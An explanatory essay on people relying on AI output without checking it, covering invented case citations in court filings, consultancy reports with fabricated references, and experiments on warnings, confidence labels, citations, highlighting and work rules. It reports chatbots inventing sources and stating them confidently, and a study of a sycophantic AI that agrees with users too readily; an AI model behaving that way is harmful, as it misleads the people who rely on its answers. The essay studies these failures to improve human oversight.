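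The prosecutor told the High Court that she had cited *R v J* in error and had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that it made no difference to the outcome, because none of the disputed principles was wrong in law.

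The judges did not establish where the citation came from. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought of herself as using a chatbot. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that the CPS already required a person to check AI output. Earlier in 2026, the CPS had admitted putting AI-invented cases before the same court in an extradition appeal.

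### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that enforces conditions on people receiving unemployment benefits. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The list included nine broken links in the footnotes, six with a stray space in the address and three that led to missing pages. Nobody could have inferred from these errors that some sources were invented, and testing links does not check sources without them, such as the two invented books that a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about on 22 August.

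The journalist soon found more errors, including a quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. The department then checked each reference and marked several "Unable to find". The report had also cited a real article with its two authors' first names swapped.

Deloitte explained the errors in three ways over the next two months. It first told the department that they were limited to "poorly transcribed citations and references", according to a letter from Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary there. In a letter to the finance department on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) disclosed that staff had used AI to shorten a court case summary and to "complete and format citations". It added that the team had been trained to check AI output against sources, and that its review had caught some errors and missed others. On 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised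 because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

The first explanation implies that the works existed and somebody copied their details incorrectly. A client who believed this would correct the footnotes and see little reason to question the text. Rishniw complained that nobody had told her department that AI was the cause. The second and third explanations are hard to reconcile, since one describes a review that missed errors and the other a failure to follow the review process.

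In the September letter, Deloitte described the two jobs as "publishing related tasks", which may explain why nobody was careful enough. Completing a citation means supplying missing details, which a language model can invent, but the description makes the work sound like formatting, where a mistake would do little harm. The team may have made the same judgement as the students who considered a chatbot fine for certain tasks.

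Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. It maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. This could be true, because much of the review concerned computer code. Deloitte's Canadian firm gave a similar assurance about a health report for a provincial government, according to Fortune (2025). That assurance is less convincing, because the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from invented papers.

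KPMG withdrew a report on AI in 2026 after the detection company GPTZero found that only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate (OECD, *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that KPMG expects staff to validate content and verify sources (The Next Web, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Anyone who checked three citations at random would have had a better than 99.9% chance of picking at least one inaccurate one. So either nobody made even a small check, or whoever did failed to recognise the errors or act on them.

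A spot check is less reliable when most of the sources are real. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy because of problems with at least 6 of its 67 academic citations. Someone who checked five of the 67 at random would have had only about a 38% chance of picking at least one of the six.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains the main public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. He leaves out hallucinations that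 an opponent alleges but the court does not address, and he does not try to list every fake citation.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed (68%) came from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. Charlotin finds American court records easier to obtain, so this share does not show that Americans are more careless.

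The total grew from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). But the failures may now be getting rarer. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, a decline Charlotin attributes mainly to better AI models. The latest figures will probably rise, since a case enters the database only after a court has written about it. The total also exaggerates recent growth because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. It has risen by 1,644 since mid-December 2025, but the quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so about 250 of the additions must date from before 2026.

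Nobody has counted the filings in which people used AI and nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database. If people used AI in 100,000 filings in the third quarter, 376 failures would be about one in 270; if they used it in a million, about one in 2,700. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The true number of failures is certainly higher, because someone has to notice an error before a judge can write about it. Searching for a case by name exposes an invented case, but not a false description of a real one. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), reached its hundredth confirmed or suspected case in October. Закон і Бізнес reports that Lee thinks these may be a small fraction of the total, because many lower-court decisions remain unpublished.

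### Rationalisations and broken processes

Charlotin's database contains little about why people failed to check, so 404 Media obtained court records from dozens of the cases for *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The table combines some of the explanations 404 Media found with those from the cases above.

| Explanation | Who gave it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
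| Did not know AI could invent sources | Schwartz; a California lawyer fined $10,000 | Why they cited decisions they had not read |
| Assumed a colleague had checked | LoDuca; a Florida lawyer who hired a paralegal | Whose job it was to check |
| Ran out of time | An Indiana lawyer with a three-day deadline | Why he kept citations he had no time to check |
| Trusted a specialist product | A Louisiana lawyer who used Westlaw Precision | Why she did not open the decisions themselves |
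| Had checked with the AI itself | Schwartz, in his first account | Why he accepted its word when his own search had failed |
| Got the details of a real source wrong | Deloitte at first; the English prosecutor | Where the wrong details came from |

A rationalisation explains an error in a way that lets a person carry on as before without testing the explanation. Schwartz's three "maybes" fit this definition best, because he says they occurred to him while he was still relying on the cases. Most of the other explanations came after someone else had exposed the error, so they can't have caused the failure to check. Deloitte's first explanation could still have prevented a thorough correction if the department had accepted it.

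When someone assumes that a colleague has checked the output, the process is usually broken. 404 Media found that this was the most common kind of explanation, with lawyers blaming assistants, paralegals and other people they had hired. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT, and the signature on the brief made it look as if a second lawyer had examined it. Each person in such a chain may trust the one before, but the process fails because nobody has the specific task of opening the sources.

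Schwartz could plead ignorance more believably than a lawyer could now, because he wrote the brief within about three months of ChatGPT's release. A law librarian quoted in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) was surprised that lawyers still make this mistake after so much news coverage. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that it persists despite court orders and training courses. Some of the lawyers may really be new to AI, but even a lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots invent decisions can catch the fake ones by reading every decision before citing it.

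Lack of time does not explain the failure to check citations in *Mata*, because Schwartz had obtained an extra month to write the brief and knew of free websites where he could look them up. Time pressure can be real in other cases, but a firm that regularly leaves no time for checking has a faulty process.

Lawyers had some reason to trust specialist products, since companies sell them for legal research. But these products also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer in Washington, DC, told a court that he had never had a problem with the AI tool from the legal publisher Lexis, and admitted ignoring its warning to check citations. If 17% of answers contained a hallucination, the chance of getting 20 answers without one would be about 2%. The rate for his questions may have been lower, but his experience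 is weak evidence of that if he had not been checking the answers.

In these records, some lawyers also excused themselves much as users excuse a chatbot by saying "it's having a bad day". One blamed vertigo and malware, another a recent bereavement, and a Michigan firm an internet outage on the night of a deadline. In Weiner's terms, these causes are temporary and beyond the person's control, so they invite sympathy and suggest that the failure will not happen again. A lawyer facing punishment has good reason to offer such a cause, whether or not it is the main one.

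People who admit they did not check AI output may still not check it the next time. In January 2026, a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* learned from his opponents that his brief contained invented quotations. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he acknowledged the next day that he had revised the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. He had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

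## Which designs and work rules make people check

A remedy for overreliance can seem to work just by making people suspicious of every answer. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, a user who rejects all of its answers avoids its errors but also loses the 80% that are right. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so a test of it must include both right and wrong answers. A recent experiment on verification buttons used only wrong answers, so it couldn't measure whether the buttons also made people reject right ones.

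### A button for checking the answer

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list and got a false answer. One such answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and each person saw one of four screens:

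- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button for checking the answer, which people could ignore
- the same kind of button, which people had to press before continuing

People found false information more credible when the assistant giving it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. A conversational style weakened this belief, so people trusted the assistant more. But the belief is a poor guide to accuracy, since a machine that cannot detect emotions could still give correct information about chemotherapy.

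The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the people who had the button used it.

People who already doubted the answer may have been the ones who pressed the optional button. The compulsory button is a better test of whether checking causes doubt, because people who believed the answer had to press it too. Because every answer was false, neither version can show whether the button improved people's judgment or just made them doubt everything.

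People may also ignore such a tool in ordinary use. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched academics use Google's Gemini, and none of the academics tried its double-check function.

### Why a general notice does little

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the same for every answer, so it cannot help users decide which answers to check. At best it reminds people to look for errors, and people stop noticing reminders they see all the time.

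In the randomised trial *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 medical students diagnosed three cases, each designed to fit two conditions. The students then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. A prominent warning beside the feedback did not change how students used it. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the trial could not show whether students who changed their minds were making a mistake.

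More strongly worded warnings change what people think of an AI more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners on 2,610 people who chatted with a sycophantic AI, one that agrees with users too readily. A banner that only identified it as an AI did not measurably change people's opinion of it. Banners that described the sycophancy made people rate it as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

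A disclaimer can even raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes a participant who became more confident in AI-generated information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. On average, people who saw a banner at the top of the page rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11, while people who saw no disclaimer rated it at 3.12. These ratings are weak evidence, since people reported being influenced by a disclaimer they had not seen, but they give no sign that the banner worked.

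The best result for a general notice comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 people were given two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

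On the logic questions, this reminder made people follow less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the right advice, as a good remedy should. On the jar task, it did not significantly improve their choices. The reminder appeared within the answer, not at the edge of the screen, and people saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues doubt the effect would last, because people learn to ignore repeated warnings.

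Neither this experiment nor the medical one shows whether a notice makes people check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and lists both as measuring only reliance.

### Confidence labels and "I'm not sure"

Because confidence labels can vary between answers, they could help people choose which answers to check. In the logic puzzles Fregosi and colleagues used, advice improved accuracy far more when the labels matched whether the advice was correct. Their other results show why a bad label is harmful.

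One score covered people whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice. A score above 1 means that rejecting the advice was more common than accepting it. The score was 0.53 when the label said high confidence and 5.96 when it said low confidence. A similar score covered people who started with the right answer and received wrong advice, with a higher score meaning that more people gave up their right answer. It was 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low one. The low-confidence label therefore made people more likely to reject both correct and wrong advice, so it helped only when the advice was wrong.

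Developers have a reason to overstate confidence. Participants rated advice labeled high-confidence as more useful (2.48 out of 4) than advice labeled low-confidence (1.87), even though the labels often misled them.

In the experiment with 5,151 people that Augenstein reports, the confidence labels were unrelated to whether an answer was right. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, which would probably kill it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence labels at 3.77 and those with low-confidence labels at 3.62. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. The effect is small, but it shows that people could not reliably tell when a label was misleading.

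People also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. Confidence labels are meant to show people what to check, but one user saw high confidence as a reason not to check, saying that if a chatbot was very confident, "I know, okay, you double-checked, you verified".

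A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had people answer unfamiliar quiz questions with a chatbot that gave a source for each answer. People opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% otherwise, but the pilot study had only six participants.

Participants' decisions changed much less than their checking. "I'm not sure" reduced acceptance of the chatbot's answers from 60% to 50% when the source was unrelated to the answer, and from 63% to 57% when the source supported it. Half of the answers were wrong, but the researchers did not report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the extra checking led to better decisions.

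### Citations that people do not open

A citation gives users something independent to check, but it can also make an answer look already checked. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got links taken from other participants' questions.

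People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, and relevant links raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues suggest that a citation works as social proof, a sign that other people endorse the claim. Being able to check may also reassure people, because a writer who expects readers to look things up has a reason to be careful. A chatbot has no such reason, and in this experiment the researchers' software found even the relevant links after ChatGPT had written the answer.

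People checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, even though hovering the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address counted as a check. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but as with the optional button, doubt may have led them to check.

People did not check sources much more often in newer chatbots, which display them more elaborately. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. This task should encourage people to open sources, but the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of them with every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction ratings were still above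 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. Some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, were easy enough to judge without a source, so the students may have had good reason to leave some links unopened.

### Passages, full texts and a second AI

Users might check more if the evidence appeared next to the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. In the study, 162 people judged answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third read an AI's explanation of the answer.

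The table shows how people did. Its first two columns follow from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues published.

| What people could consult | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 19% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 60% | 2% | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences could have been due to chance. But these combined scores hid overreliance. People with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article, and were just as confident in their judgments.

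People who used the passages saved time and accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also rejected the most right ones. Three paragraphs may not contain enough to confirm an answer that summarises a whole article. For the lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over people with the passages could have been due to chance.

The best choice depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If the same rates held when only 5 of 100 answers were wrong, people shown passages would accept 1 wrong answer and reject 15 right ones. People shown the AI explanation would accept 3 wrong answers and reject 2 right ones. Fifteen needless searches may be justified to stop two more errors when the question is about a drug dose, but they would not be for a list of film recommendations.

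The study's design made the AI explanation a weak check. Participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer, but GPT-OSS-20B produced both the answers and the explanations. The researchers also instructed it to justify each answer, although it sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong. Irons and colleagues suggest that an AI asked to argue both for and against an answer might do better.

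### "Are you sure?" and second opinions

Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" has a similar weakness. The chatbot has no new evidence unless it looks something up, and the question itself may push it to change its answer. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. When challenged, it stands by 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they show how little its reply might be worth:

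| | Stands by the answer | Changes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong at first | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

When the chatbot keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is wrong falls only from 10% to 8.6%. When it changes its answer, the original is right in 45 of 65 cases. A change is still a useful warning, because the other 31% of those original answers were wrong, but it is a reason to look the fact up rather than accept the new answer.

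Few people ask chatbots how confident they are. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users that Augenstein reports, asking this and comparing several chatbots were among the least common ways of checking. The most common was looking for more information online.

A second model is a better check if it makes different errors. Suppose the first model gets 100 answers wrong. If the second repeats 10 of those errors, comparing their answers exposes the other 90. If it repeats 60, the comparison exposes only 40, and the user may feel surer about the 60 wrong answers on which the models agree. Models learn from much of the same text, so both may miss a fact that is rare in it. For example, all three newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tested failed to identify the film vehicle.

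Comparing models may still help, since Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to look for another source, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, especially on an obscure topic.

### Making people answer first

Designers can also add a step that makes people think before accepting the AI's answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. For example, a program might hide its answer until the user enters their own, or ask the user why its answer could be wrong.

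*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the earlier trials. In one-off decisions, forcing people to commit to an answer or withholding information reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. This fits the formula in which the benefit of a check has to exceed the effort it takes. But three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among those who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

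Designs that force people to think can also annoy them. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the methods that reduced overreliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. Users may switch to a less demanding chatbot if they can, though an employer can require staff to use the slower tool.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can still use it poorly. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered first. On the logic questions, participants' accuracy rose from 36% to 46% after they saw the advice. It would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong choice than after a right one.

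Bo and colleagues also tested advice that gave the reasoning but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out. This made people reject more bad advice on both tasks, but they took longer. On the jar task, they also ignored more good advice by the most sensitive measure. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

These methods suit questions that a person can attempt alone. A student looking for references cannot write down the right article first. But she could decide in advance what would show that a source is real, such as a catalogue entry with the same author and title, and look for it before adding the source to her bibliography.

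### Highlighting what may be wrong

Highlighting adds less work because it points people to particular words. In 2024, MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested it on 140 Accenture researchers (Fortune, 2024), who had 70 hours to write two company summaries from ChatGPT drafts and could use any other sources. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three groups. One saw drafts with no highlighting. Another saw likely errors in orange and a list of missing information in blue. The third saw both of these, plus purple highlighting on text that was probably correct.

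Highlighting reduced missed errors by about 24% in the first task and 9% in the second. It made a bigger difference to omissions. People found 17% of them without highlighting, 54% with errors and omissions marked, and 48% with all three colours. Even with a list of what was missing, people overlooked about half of it.

The purple highlighting seems to have slowed people down without helping them. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer on the first task and 61% longer on the second than people who saw no highlighting. When only errors and omissions were marked, the extra time was not statistically significant.

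The test took place at work and used a familiar task, which makes it more realistic than most. But the tool was hypothetical, and people had helped prepare its highlighting. A real tool would miss some errors and highlight some correct text. The published results also do not include how often people deleted correct statements. Highlighting did not affect how much people said they trusted such tools, so a survey about trust would not have shown its benefit.

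Bo and colleagues tested highlighting that a chatbot could produce by itself, colouring words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. Of their three remedies, it had the least effect on reliance, and it gave people a worse impression of the advice. In the jar task, people became less willing to adopt good estimates in full. A low probability can mean just that several wordings would do, so it is a much cruder signal than a person's judgment that a statement may be false. Augenstein cites another study with the same trade-off, in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

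### Rules at work

Employers can require staff to check a chatbot's output, while the chatbot can only suggest it. The table lists five rules that address the failures in the court and consulting cases, what each would need to include, and what supports it.

| Rule | What it needs | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Named sign-off | One person opens every source and records having done so | Advice; court cases show that a signature alone can fail |
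| Time for checking | Hours in the schedule, and staff who know the subject | Advice; indirect evidence from deadlines |
| Error log by task | The task, the error and how somebody found it | Proposal; indirect evidence from feedback |
| Spot checks | A random sample and a rule for what happens after an error | Arithmetic |
| Planted test errors | Realistic errors, and a list for removing them afterwards | Experiments use them to measure people, not to train them |

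No trial in this section randomly assigned teams to work with or without one of these rules. The closest evidence comes from the Accenture test, which changed the text people worked on, and from Shaw and Nave. They found that pay and immediate feedback together made people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. An error log could provide some of that feedback, though usually much later.

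The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, whose advice is typical, recommends treating a chatbot's outputs as suggestions and having a person review those with a high impact. Anything that affects safety, money, legal position or security should go to a qualified person or trusted source, and no output should trigger a payment or system change without a check. These precautions are sensible, but the centre gives no evidence of how much they reduce errors.

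Sign-off is the rule people can most easily follow without really checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca signed a brief after reading it for flow, and a second prosecutor approved the English prosecutor's decision. A form that asks "Have you reviewed this?" encourages the same kind of reading. It is harder to complete without opening the sources if it asks for the page on which each source supports the claim.

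Setting aside time for checking removes one obstacle, but the people Anthropic interviewed mentioned a lack of expertise more often than a lack of time. A junior employee given an extra hour to check a contract may read it carefully and still not recognise an error.

### A spot check of 20 outputs

Suppose a team uses a chatbot to produce 400 outputs a month, and 5% of them, or 20, are wrong. A manager checks 20 at random. The chance that a single output is right is 0.95, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

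1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The manager will therefore find nothing wrong in more than a third of months. A clean sample is weak evidence that the outputs are reliable, since even an error rate of 14% would produce one about 5% of the time. The manager would need to check 59 outputs for a 95% chance of including an error when 5% of outputs are wrong.

These sums assume that the manager recognises every error. If the manager recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 falls to about 56%.

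A spot check also removes few errors. On average, the sample contains one of the month's 20 errors, and the other 19 go out. Its main use is to show whether the team needs to check more. At five minutes each, 20 checks take 100 minutes, while checking all 400 outputs would take over 33 hours. The manager should decide beforehand how to respond to an error, such as by checking all similar outputs, because otherwise it is easy to correct the one error and excuse it as a bad day.

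An error log shows where errors cluster, so the manager can choose a more useful sample. Suppose 300 of the outputs are routine letters, 3 of them wrong, and 100 are summaries of legal cases, 17 of them wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. If the manager takes all 20 checks from the legal summaries, the chance of including an error rises from 64% to about 98%. The manager should still sample some letters, because the log contains only the errors that somebody noticed.

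A manager can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose the manager adds 20 false statements to a month's drafts and reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If they also catch 30 real errors, and real errors are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 50 real errors, so 20 got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so between about 7 and 53 real errors could have got through.

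Planting errors is risky because any that nobody removes become real errors. Staff may also resent being tested, or learn to recognize the kinds of mistakes the manager plants. The manager should also count how many correct statements reviewers reject, because a reviewer who marks every sentence as doubtful would catch every planted error.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override or ignore its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

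The Act originally said this would apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original date may therefore no longer be binding.

Article 14 covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, so it does not apply to most everyday chatbot use, such as a student looking for references or a consultant formatting footnotes. Even where it applies, awareness is a modest requirement, since the trials of warning notices suggest that people can know an AI makes mistakes and still follow its advice.

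The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule specifies both the check and who must make it. Separate verification also matters because a second person who only reads the first person's conclusion can repeat LoDuca's mistake.
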